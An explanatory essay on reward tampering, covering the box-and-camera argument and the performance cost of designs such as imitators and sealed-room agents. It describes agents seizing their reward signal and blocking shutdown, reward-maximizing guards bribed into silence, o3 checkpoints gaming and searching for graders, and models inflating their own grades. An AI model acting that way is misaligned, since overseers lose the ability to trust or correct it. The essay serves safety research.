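# The capability cost of AI designs that have no incentive to tamper with their own reward

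## Why a reward maximizer might tamper, and what it costs to prevent it

In reinforcement learning (RL), an artificial intelligence (AI) system, called an agent, takes actions and receives observations and numerical rewards in return. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, to increase the reward. RL has produced programs that beat people at chess and Go, and AI companies now use it heavily to train language models for work such as programming.

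In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the computer scientists Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter trace the underlying problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to successive patients to cure as many as possible. Each cure is a reward, and at the start nobody knows which treatment earns more of them. Trying the treatment that looks worse may lose a cure now but gain many later, so the right choice depends on how many patients are still to come. An agent's optimization horizon is the stretch of future rewards it counts when scoring an action. Designers can set it as a fixed number of steps, or as a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. Only the next reward matters when γ = 0, while roughly the next hundred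 matter when γ = 0.99.

A long-horizon reward maximizer is an agent that chooses actions to maximize its total reward over a long future. Its rewards reach it through a physical and human process called reward provision, such as a person typing a rating or a program running tests. The agent tampers when it intervenes in this process to get high reward whether or not anyone's task gets done. Researchers have proposed several kinds of agent that would have no reason to tamper, including imitators of people and agents with short horizons, but all of them give up some performance. The size of that loss and whether companies would accept it are relevant to a 2024 proposal by Cohen and co-authors to ban the most capable long-term planning agents.

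### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argued that a capable enough agent would tamper with its reward even if its designers knew exactly what they wanted. In their thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. This assumes away the difficulty of putting human wishes into a formula. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions change the reward.

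The agent's past data fit at least two hypotheses about where reward comes from. Under the box hypothesis, reward equals the number on the box, while under the camera hypothesis, it equals the number the camera sees. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every past reward perfectly, and more data of the same sort will never show which is true. If the box hypothesis is true, the agent should improve the world, but if the camera hypothesis is true, it can get just as much reward by showing the camera a slip of paper with a 1 on it.

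An agent with a long future ahead has good reason to find out which hypothesis is right, and it can do so easily by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera and checking which number it receives as reward. It receives the number on the paper, so it drops the box hypothesis and from then on pursues whatever makes the camera see a 1. This result was certain because reward always passes through the camera. In the abstract's words, the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

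One might try to teach the agent otherwise by holding papers up to the camera during training and marking those rewards as void. Cohen discussed this suggestion in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The marking must reach the agent through some physical signal, such as a button press, so a slightly longer camera hypothesis still fits everything the agent has seen. Under that hypothesis, reward is what the camera sees while nobody presses the button. Cohen thought that enough moves of this kind might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it, and he wanted others to look into the idea.

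The piece of paper is only the experiment, however, and would be a poor long-term plan because people would notice and switch the agent off, ending its reward. The same goes for editing the memory cell where the reward is stored. To collect maximal reward for a very long time, the agent must also stop anyone from interrupting it. It can always do more to prevent this, since raising the probability of uninterrupted reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ still counts as an improvement, whatever energy it takes. Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Conversation that people would be competing with such an agent for every joule of usable energy.

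Cohen told the Center for AI Policy in another podcast interview that using other AI systems to guard the reward fails if those systems are reward maximizers too. The strongest agent can set every guard's reward to the maximum and keep it there in exchange for the guards not intervening, and no human employer can offer them as much. This is a reason to build a different kind of agent instead of adding safeguards around one that would disable them if it could.

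### Six assumptions, and the designs that break them

The conclusion is drastic and it rests on six assumptions, which Cohen went through by number with Hear This Idea:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so gathers information when the information is worth more than it costs.
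3. It does not start out with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis and against the camera hypothesis.
4. Experiments that could separate the two hypotheses cost it little.
5. With a rich enough set of actions, taking over the world is probably possible.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable opponent in a contest, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions imply an agent that runs the experiment and comes to care about the signal. Adding the last two makes the outcome catastrophic. None of them holds everywhere. A chess program violates assumption 3, because the hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than one that includes a planet, a computer and a person reading the screen, and a rational agent would spend no effort on testing the more complex hypothesis. But an agent whose job already requires a detailed model of cameras,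 computers and people needs to add very little to that model to represent the camera hypothesis. The assumption is therefore more likely to hold for agents with more general jobs, which are the agents companies most want to sell.

| Design | Assumption it is meant to break | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learner, which acts as a human demonstrator would | 2 | It predicts a person's action and does no planning for reward |
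| Short-horizon agent | 4, and also 5 if it works in a sealed room | An experiment uses up much of the time that counts |
| Quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction q of the actions a reference policy might take | 2 | It samples from ordinary behaviour and does not search for the single best plan |
| Pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst plausible model of the world | 2 | Some plausible model predicts that an unfamiliar experiment ends badly |
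| Reward learner, which treats rewards or human behaviour as evidence about an unknown goal | 3 | Evidence from behaviour may make the tampering hypothesis less plausible from the start |

Cohen makes the links for short horizons and sealed rooms directly, but qualifies the one for reward learners with a "maybe". Cohen also mentions having designed an agent that violates assumption 2, apparently the pessimistic one. The link for imitators and quantilizers follows from how they choose actions.

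Shortening an agent's horizon does not remove its incentive to tamper if tampering is instant and carries no penalty. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, consider an agent that can set its observed reward to the maximum of 1 at any moment, while honest work earns at most r per step, with r below 1. With discount factor γ, tampering now is worth 1 plus the best possible future, γ/(1 − γ), while honest work now is worth at most r plus that same future. Tampering is therefore better by at least 1 − r for every γ, including γ = 0, where the agent cares only about its next reward.

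The agent's horizon starts to matter when tampering takes preparation. Suppose the agent must spend k steps with no reward before it can receive a reward of 1 at every step, while honest work gives a reward of r at every step. Over a horizon of H steps, tampering yields a total of H − k and honest work yields rH, so tampering yields more only if H is greater than k/(1 − r). With illustrative values of r = 0.8 and k = 1,000, the break-even horizon is 5,000 steps. At r = 0.99 it is 100,000. An agent that already does well by honest means has less to gain from tampering, so its designers can give it a longer horizon before tampering becomes worthwhile. Uncertainty about whether tampering would succeed makes the break-even horizon longer still.

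### Do trained systems seek reward at all?

All of this concerns agents that choose actions for the reward they expect. Training on reward need not produce such an agent, and Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it usually won't. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. For example, a robot might get a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Its computations while it works are about rubbish, so training strengthens its dispositions to find rubbish and put it away. When the robot later learns that pressing a button also delivers the reward, its past rewards haven't strengthened decisions to press it. The robot can also foresee that pressing the button would change its goals and leave more rubbish on the floor, so it leaves the button alone.

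Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for everything that goes along with high reward, such as reaching the goal. Evolution similarly selected for reproductive success but did not produce creatures that pursue it for its own sake.

Turner's essay is narrower than its title suggests. Turner grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as an explicit reward maximizer, would seize its reward, and only denies that AIXI resembles anything people will train. A 2023 note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which training adjusts the policy directly and the agent does not plan with a learned model of the world. Turner also allows that a broad range of training tasks might strengthen reward-directed thinking, because reward is what the tasks have in common. The essay also quotes Quintin Pope's remark that the robot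 might well want control of the button to keep anyone from changing its values, so an agent that doesn't care about reward could still interfere with how reward is provided.

Cohen's reply to Hear This Idea begins with an agent that faces a broad range of tasks, such as a long series of unfamiliar video games, each played fifty times. To do well, the agent must use the early plays of each game to learn what raises the score and the later ones to raise it. Whether the score is called "reward" doesn't matter. The agent treats some observation as evidence about its goal, and since a physical process produces that observation, the agent can intervene in the process. Cohen accepts the objection that a chess program just tries to win at chess, but he describes such a program as having an enormous built-in bias about what reward is, which violates assumption 3. This description is useful because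 it leaves the developer to explain where such a strong bias comes from.

Cohen points out that evolution is slow and works only on lives that people have actually lived, so it has not had time to fit human behaviour to a world with sperm banks. An RL algorithm with a model of the world can generate such cases and train on them before they occur.

Turner and Cohen agree that an agent that explicitly searches for plans with high predicted reward would tamper. They disagree about how often ordinary training produces something equivalent, which can be measured, at least in part. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from its RL training, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on synthetic documents in which the automatic grader rewards finishing the task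 while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with those preferences swapped. Any difference in behaviour between the copies then comes from their beliefs about what the grader rewards and what the leadership prefers.

To finish a task, a late checkpoint broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader also increasingly influenced neutral choices such as quotation mark style, while behaviour in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

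Turner had expected reward-directed values to form late and stay weak. The o3 run fits "late" but casts considerable doubt on "weak". However, it shows a model doing what is thought to score well with the grader, not altering the grader, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They also report that o3 checkpoints opened the grading script or searched for the grader in up to a third of samples on tests designed to elicit reward-seeking. This comes closer to interfering with the process that provides reward, but still falls short of taking control of it. Their measure cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader to protect some other aim. This distinction hardly matters for choosing a design, since both models would have a motive to interfere.

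### What a safer design gives up

The capability cost of a restricted design is the true performance lost by using it instead of an unrestricted reward maximizer built with similar resources. True performance is how well the system does what its designers wanted. It can differ from measured reward, which is the score the system trains on.

Some designs have a lower maximum capability. A perfect imitator of a person does what that person would have done. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that predicting a writer's words exactly might take more cognitive capacity than the writer has, and that the imitator would use all of it to write an essay hardly better than the writer's. Extra computation makes the imitation more accurate but does not improve the essay, unless somebody retrains the imitator towards another objective, and then it is no longer just an imitator.

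Other designs can reach high performance but require human labor to get there. The pessimistic agent hands control to a human mentor whenever all its options look bad, though this happens less often as it learns. An overseer who rates each action spends hours that an automatic test would not need. A company can pay for this labor, but the comparison holds resources equal, so paying overseers and demonstrators leaves less money for computation.

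Restrictions can also rule out certain uses of a system. In one of Cohen's own proposals, the agent works in a sealed room with a single operator, and its episode ends before the door opens. The agent may reason as well as any existing system, but everything useful it finds has to pass through the operator's understanding. Cohen conceded in the same interview that it could not deal with the economy at high frequency. It would not help a customer who needs an agent to trade on an exchange or repair a live server.

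These losses change differently over time, so a single figure for what safety sacrifices would be misleading. Limiting an agent to human-level performance sacrifices nothing on tasks where that level is enough, but on other tasks the loss grows as unrestricted agents improve. Oversight takes less effort as the agent learns to ask less often. An agent excluded from a market remains completely excluded until someone relaxes the restriction.

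### When the lower score is the better system

Capability cost is a loss of true performance, so measuring it by test scores can make a loss look like a gain, or the reverse. In an invented example, a company wants an agent to repair 100 software faults and scores it by how many repairs pass an automatic test.

| Agent (invented figures) | Repairs that pass the test: measured reward | Faults really repaired: true performance |
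|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, does not tamper | 90 | 85 |
| Unrestricted, rewrites the test | 100 | 40 |
| Restricted | 75 | 72 |

The restricted agent makes 13 fewer real repairs than an unrestricted agent that leaves the test alone, and 32 more than one that rewrites the test. A company that puts the chance of tampering at p should expect 85 − 45p real repairs from the unrestricted agent, so the restricted agent is the better choice once p exceeds 13/45, or about 29%. The company can't reach this conclusion from the test scores, which put the unrestricted agent 15 points ahead if it is honest and 25 points ahead if it cheats. Its lead grows when it cheats, even though it then makes fewer real repairs. The table's figure of 40 repairs assumes ordinary cheating, which the company can eventually discover and stop. The outcome that Cohen and co-authors fear can't be measured in repaired faults,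 and most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the agent.

Africa and Ting produced the same reversal with real models. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks and varied the source of the reward. Under external grading, Llama's summaries of news articles received a reward of about 0.20, equal to their measured accuracy. When the model's own grade served as its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 and accuracy fell to about 0.05, so a developer who looked only at reward would have chosen the less accurate system.

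Plain overconfidence accounts for more than half of that inflation on summaries. When the model graded itself but the grade had no effect on its reward, its grades still ran about 0.55 above its accuracy, against 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Tampering also only required writing down a high number, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a model would find a harder route. Mistral's result on single-digit arithmetic may be more worrying for a buyer. It kept an accuracy of 0.75 and still inflated its grades, so a check that it could do the work would have found nothing alarming.

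## Imitation learners and the limit set by their demonstrators

An imitation learner trains on records that each pair a situation with the action a person, the demonstrator, took in it. The situation might be a Go position and the action an expert's next move, or the situation might be the start of a sentence and the action the writer's next word. A neural network takes in the situation s and gives every possible action a probability. Each training step raises the probability of the demonstrator's action a by moving the network's parameters θ slightly in the direction ∂log p(a|s)/∂θ. After many millions of steps, the network can act by drawing actions from its probabilities.

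Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained a network this way for DeepMind's program AlphaGo, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time, while the best earlier result from another group was 44.4%. They then improved a copy of the network by RL, having it play against earlier versions of itself. The training formula stayed the same, except that they multiplied each adjustment by z, which was +1 if the copy went on to win and −1 if it lost. Multiplying by z makes training strengthen whatever preceded a win. Imitation training doesn't use the results of an action, so an imitator has no reward to tamper with.

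### Errors that grow with the length of the task

An imitator that rarely makes mistakes can still fail at a long task. Suppose it errs with probability ε per step when its situation resembles those in the records. One error can take it somewhere the records don't cover, where it predicts poorly and makes more errors. Good drivers seldom have two wheels in a ditch, so their records don't show how to get out of one. In a task of T steps, the first error can come at any step and can spoil up to T steps after it, so the expected number of errors can be as high as T²ε. If errors did not lead to one another, it would be only Tε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, these figures are 10 errors and 0.1 errors.

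*Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026) connects this quadratic growth to learning offline, from a fixed set of records. The remedy is to let the learner interact with its environment, so that it makes its own mistakes and learns to recover from them. Some of the methods Swamy analyses need only access to the environment, while others also need an expert who can answer questions as the learner trains. Interaction helps most when a task is long and people could recover from the learner's mistakes, but the records seldom show them doing so. In those cases, it can bring the bound back down to Tε.

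However, practice requires somewhere to make mistakes. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) notes that all earlier theory assumed an environment that restarts, as when a driving agent gets a new car after every crash. A simulator can provide restarts for some jobs, but not for a sales representative who emails a software company's clients, because nobody can restart a relationship with a real client or simulate everything clients might want. Many of the jobs that companies would like to give to agents are like this.

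### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator for a world that never restarts. It begins with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which raises the weight of models that gave the action a high probability. It then shortlists every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. With α = 0.01, the shortlist never has more than 100 models.

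For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any shortlisted model π gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the leftover probability θ to ask the demonstrator to choose:

θ = 1 − Σₐ min π(a | history)

For example, suppose one model of a shop assistant assigns probability 0.7 to a refund and 0.3 to an apology, while another assigns 0.5 to each. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it offers a refund with probability 0.5, apologizes with probability 0.3, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining 0.2. If the models instead assigned 0.9 and 0.1 to a refund, the lower probability for each action would be 0.1, and the imitator would ask 80% of the time. It never takes an action on its own that any shortlisted model rules out.

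The guarantees assume that one of the candidate models is exactly right. If that model's prior weight is w, it stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Making α smaller therefore makes the imitator safer, but it also lengthens the shortlist and leads to more questions. With |A| possible actions, and θₜ the probability of asking at step t, the bound on questions is

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ s, where s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

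The sum over all time is finite, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, but the imitator may never stop asking. An imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy a bound of this kind, because the cubes of these probabilities have a finite sum. It would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and continue to ask after that.

The bound on unlikely events follows from how the imitator picks actions. While the right model is on the shortlist, the imitator's own probability for an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. When it asks, the demonstrator chooses as usual. The total probability of any action is therefore at most 1 + θₜ times what it would be with the demonstrator in charge, and these factors multiply over time. Suppose a bad event would have probability p over t steps if the demonstrator acted throughout. If the imitator runs instead,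 the probability that the event happens while the right model stays on the shortlist is at most

t²s / (log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3)))³, where x = t²s / 27p.

An event that would be extremely unlikely if the demonstrator were acting remains unlikely when the imitator acts. If the demonstrator would never cause the event, its probability under the imitator is zero. The theorem also requires that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts differently to an action depending on who chose it.

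Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and each client wants these choices to follow certain probabilities. A client quits once the recommendations clearly don't fit those probabilities. The imitator had about half a million candidate models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Clients wanted a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator needed help with about 4% of recommendations.

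The theorems guarantee far less than this. The toy problem used α = 10⁻¹⁴, and if all the candidate models start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the bound on bad events falls below 1 only when p is smaller than e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The theorem shows that such an imitator can exist and the direction in which the risk changes, but it gives no safety figure that a developer could use. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and do not know if anyone can improve it.

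Cohen and colleagues also concede that in many settings no candidate model will match the demonstrator exactly, and that they can't offer general guidance on estimating w, which designers need to set α. A list of plausible models of a real office worker would be enormous, so engineers would have to approximate it. The simplest way is to train several imitators and ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and co-authors in which this made the imitator more robust. The capability cost is the demonstrator's time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), which uses the cautious imitator to restrain an RL agent, lists the continuing need for human oversight as a possibly significant drawback.

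### The ceiling, and how Go programs passed it

An imitator that chooses actions with exactly the demonstrator's probabilities has the same expected result as the demonstrator on any task, however much it has to know to predict people. To adapt an example from Cohen's interview with the Center for AI Policy, a system that predicts news articles from every year and on every subject needs more knowledge than any journalist has, but each article it writes is only about as useful as a journalist's.

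In Go, we can measure how much this ceiling reduces playing strength, because DeepMind built programs with and without human examples and rated them on the Elo scale. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The 2016 figures come from Silver, Huang and colleagues, and the 2017 figures come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues.

| Player | How it learned | Looks ahead during play | Elo |
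|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained network (2016) | Imitation | No | 1,517 |
| Human-trained networks with search (2016) | Imitation | Yes | 2,416 |
| AlphaGo on one machine (2016) | Imitation, then RL from self-play | Yes | 2,890 |
| Fan Hui, European champion (2016) | – | – | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui (2017) | Imitation, then RL from self-play | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol (2017) | Similar to AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,739 |
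| AlphaGo Master (2017) | RL from self-play, with human data | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone (2017) | RL from self-play only | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | RL from self-play only | Yes | 5,185 |

The two sets of ratings are roughly comparable, since the program that beat Fan Hui scored 3,140 in the first tournament and 3,144 in the second. The human-trained network scored far below Fan Hui, between a program ranked 2-dan amateur (1,298) and one ranked 6-dan (1,929). An expert reads ahead before choosing a move, while the network has a few milliseconds to predict the move that reading would produce, and it was wrong on 43% of positions.

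Self-play can't be credited with the whole difference of about 1,500 points between the two networks that play without looking ahead, because the later network also had a better design. In separate tests, two changes to the design had each added about 600 points to a program's rating. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison by training a network of AlphaGo Zero's own design to predict human moves. This network became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves and who would win their games, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

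Silver, Huang and colleagues used RL to improve a copy of the 2016 program's human-trained network. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, a lead of about 240 Elo points, but the original still guided the program's search better. The researchers suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on a single best one.

These large gains depended on conditions that few jobs meet. The rules of Go provide a perfect simulator, every game has a clear winner, and AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Programming with automatic tests comes closer to these conditions than most office work does.

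### Safe because human, or safe because weak?

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, AI Magazine, 2025) argues that advanced imitators would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let people die out would be imitating people very badly, and more advanced imitators should imitate them better. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts such an outcome needs a careful argument for each step.

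They then answer six arguments, most of which involve some part of the imitator that pursues a goal of its own. In one, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting people well requires deciding what to pay attention to. Some subroutine makes these decisions with the goal of accurate prediction, and it could serve this goal best by first taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine's choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation before it finished, so the simplest model of what those choices do covers only that computation. An imitator does have to understand the Earth, including the computer it runs on, but the Earth only contains the choices that the subroutine actually made. Comparing options would also require modeling how the choices it didn't make would have affected the world, which adds complexity without improving any prediction.

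The argument from deception, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and co-authors, is harder to dismiss. In this argument, the subroutine has some unrelated goal and knows that training will change it if it predicts badly. It therefore imitates people well until training ends, and then acts on its own goal. Cohen and Hutter doubt that it would form these beliefs, since predicting people doesn't require any idea of a world that continues after the next training step. They add that the subroutine's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of whatever part does the real imitating. A constant "yes" would work just as well, so training should gradually put the subroutine's parameters to better use. They say this argument is not conclusive and depends on how the network is built, because the two parts might share parameters.

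Their other replies are shorter:

- David Krueger, a computer scientist, suggested that "achieve X optimally" may be a simpler description of some human actions than "achieve X as a person would". Cohen and Hutter answer that no one has ever taken over the world just to make sure of X, so the data clearly distinguish the two.
- In a short story by the writer Gwern Branwen, an AI comes to believe that it is a character in a tale about superintelligence. A human author can't write a plan that would really conquer the world, so an imitation of the author can't either.
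- Yudkowsky also pointed out that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. But a simulated plan is only a description until something carries it out.
- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, imagined that the imitator might attribute its data to intelligent beings who broadcast them in order to influence our world later. Cohen and Hutter find this more complicated than the same explanation without the beings.

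I expect the deception argument to matter most to a developer, because Cohen and Hutter's main argument depends on imitation staying accurate in rare situations.

 

Good average accuracy does not guarantee this, as the growth of errors over long tasks shows. Hardly any records cover a real chance to seize power. In that situation, the cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda would probably ask for help, but an ordinary one would act without asking. The argument also applies only to pure imitators. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that a chatbot trained further on human ratings is technically a reinforcement learner, although most of its strength came from imitating human text.

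The AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepted the paper's conclusion but not its reasoning in comments on Grilo's 2024 forum post *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which shared an earlier version. He objected that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so the fact that it hasn't happened is no evidence of what people would do if they could. He thinks imitators are probably safe because they are unlikely to become overwhelmingly powerful. But countless designs are safe for that reason, and he considers it unsound to rely on weakness in the long run.

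Vasco Grilo replied that most people don't want that much power. Someone who received $10 million would rather put it in an index fund than take great risks to turn it into $10 trillion, and a good imitator would share this attitude. Grilo added that people tend to gain power gradually, and that many imitators would exist at once, so no single one would suddenly pull ahead. Barnett answered that this again confuses what people want with what they can do. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people who were able to get and keep $10 trillion would take it without broad consent.

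The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that some people want mass death and that someone could train an imitator on them. Grilo answered that such groups won't train the most powerful models, and that few people who call for a smaller population would kill to get it. This reply depends on who can afford to train a model rather than on any property of imitation.

Barnett is right about the first half of Cohen and Hutter's argument, since we can't use history to distinguish unwillingness from inability. The second half is a claim about motives: very few people would accept extinction. Barnett says he is "pretty confident" of this too. But tyranny would still be possible, and Grilo agreed that a random person who suddenly controlled humanity would pose a significant risk of it.

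A weak reward maximizer becomes more dangerous as its developers improve it, because it gets better at finding ways to obtain reward. An imitator given more data and computation instead gets closer to its demonstrator and then stops improving. It stays safe as long as developers are content with human-level actions.

### Getting more than one person's work out of imitators

Developers have several ways to get more from an imitator without changing how it picks each action, and one is to run it faster. An imitator that works 100 times as fast as a person could do about 20 weeks of office work in a day. If it has to ask for help, however, the demonstrator answers at human speed. Suppose it asks about 4% of the time, as in the restaurant example, and each answer takes as long as the person would have needed for that step. The whole job would then go only about 20 times as fast, and faster hardware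 could not raise this above 25 times unless the imitator learned to ask less often. A faster imitator would still have human motives, but the argument from history would be weaker, because no person has ever had years of thinking time for each month their rivals had. An ordinary imitator would also take many more steps before anyone checked its work, so its errors could grow larger.

Many copies can work in parallel, which helps with answering a thousand customers but not with finishing a single long proof. Each copy acts like a person, so the argument about motives applies to each. However, a thousand copies of one demonstrator are less varied than a thousand people, so if that demonstrator belongs to Barnett's 10%, all the copies do too.

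Taking a majority vote among several imitators can give more accurate answers than the demonstrator does. If 25 imitators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Voting can't correct a mistake that all the imitators share, such as a false belief common among the people they learned from. Of these methods, voting weakens the safety argument least, because the winning answer is one that people commonly give. Choosing the answer with the highest predicted score would weaken it more, because that is itself a search for high scores.

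Cohen suggested having imitators oversee one another. Unlike reward-maximizing guards, imitators only become more like people as they improve, so Cohen expected a chain of them to behave like "an organization of humans", but gave no experimental evidence for this. Organizations can design aircraft and run hospitals, which no single person can do, so a chain could be far more capable than a single imitator. Organizations have also conquered countries, so Barnett's point about ability applies more strongly to a chain. Using different demonstrators for workers and reviewers would at least make them less likely to share the same faults.

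The remaining routes make the system choose actions for their results, so its resemblance to a person no longer limits what it will do. In Go, adding a search for winning moves raised the human-trained networks' rating from 1,517 to 2,416 without any RL. Retraining towards another objective might let the system use abilities that the imitator had needed only for prediction, though Cohen was unsure how easy this would be. A company that already has a good imitator has most of what it needs to take either route.

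## Agents that care only about one sealed episode

Once a system chooses actions for their results, its designers need another way to stop it from seizing control of its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, which plans as well as it can, but only for rewards it receives inside a locked room. It runs in episodes of m steps each, and in each one maximizes only that episode's reward.

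### One episode from start to finish

Before an episode begins, the agent uses its records of all earlier episodes to pick the most probable model of the world. It also estimates how much it would learn if a human mentor chose the actions. The higher this estimate, the more likely the agent is to let the mentor control the whole episode. A different person, the operator, sits in the room and gives the rewards.

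The operator starts the episode and the door locks. At each step, the agent displays a text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent can act only by displaying text, so it can't send messages or run programs elsewhere.

To leave, the operator presses a button. The computer ends the episode, entering a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and only then opens the door. The operator can now tell people what the agent proposed, or build it, but nothing that happens outside can change the episode's rewards. The agent does nothing more until an operator starts another episode.

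This design differs from older proposals to "box" an AI because it locks the operator in. Cohen told Hear This Idea that in the older proposals, the agent could talk to someone outside the box, who could carry out its plans while the agent still stood to gain from them.

The room must let no information out during an episode. Cohen and colleagues sketched a glass box inside two concrete ones, separated by near-vacuums and surrounded by a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. They consider the resulting risk to the operator much smaller than a coal miner's, and they think a large company could afford to build the structure. The hardest leak to close is vibration through the box's solid support. They outlined a noise-cancelling scheme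 for this but did not work out the engineering.

### Learning from every episode, planning for one

An agent that plans for an afternoon can still learn from years of experience. Cohen distinguished two quantities when Hear This Idea asked whether short episodes would limit the agent's abilities. The horizon of concern is the agent's optimization horizon, while the horizon of learning is how much of its past it learns from. BoMAI shortens only the horizon of concern, as its two main calculations show:

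- The agent updates the weights of its world-models by Bayes' rule, using everything it has observed since the first episode.
- The value of a plan is the expected sum of rewards from now until step m of the current episode.

After 10,000 episodes, the agent can use what it has learned from all of them about chemistry or its operators to score well in the next one.

An agent that cares only about the current episode will not give up reward in that episode to learn something useful for later ones. In Thompson's problem of the two treatments, an agent that counts only the current patient always gives the treatment that looks better so far, no matter how many patients are waiting. BoMAI relies on its mentor for this kind of exploration. Cohen explained why it doesn't explore by itself in the comments on his 2019 forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. An agent using the self-directed methods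 he had considered would be insatiably curious, and would have to try killing everyone to rule out that this was a "weird cheat code".

### What the theorems guarantee

The results about performance assume that the agent's candidate world-models include the true one, and that its candidate models of the mentor include the mentor's real policy. This assumption makes BoMAI impossible to run, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Given the assumption, Cohen and colleagues proved a limit on the mentor's work:

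E[Σ pᵢ²] ≤ ηU / (w₁w₂)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the mentor takes over episode i, and η sets how readily the agent asks for help. U is the entropy of the agent's starting beliefs, which measures how much it has to learn, while w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights of the true mentor policy and the true world-model. The sum is finite because the agent asks in proportion to what it expects to learn, and it starts with a finite amount to learn. As with the cautious imitator, the agent's requests become rarer but may never stop. An agent that asked with probability i^(−0.6) would hand over roughly 600 of its first million episodes to the mentor.

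They also proved that, in the limit, the agent's expected reward per episode is at least the mentor's. The agent's predictions become accurate for both the mentor's behavior and its own. Since it picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, it can't keep falling short of the mentor by any fixed margin.

BoMAI's mentor sets a minimum for its performance but doesn't limit it the way a demonstrator limits an imitator. Cohen and colleagues speculate that BoMAI would earn vastly more reward than a human could, because no person learns everything they could from their observations. Given enough data about cancer, the agent might propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor were bad at studying the disease.

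The safety result is harder to obtain because the agent must also believe that the outside world can't affect its reward. The computer stores each reward in a memory cell. The agent could hypothesize that its reward is the number the operator enters, or that it is whatever the cell contains. If nobody has altered the cell, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, as with the box and camera hypotheses. An agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later changes the cell.

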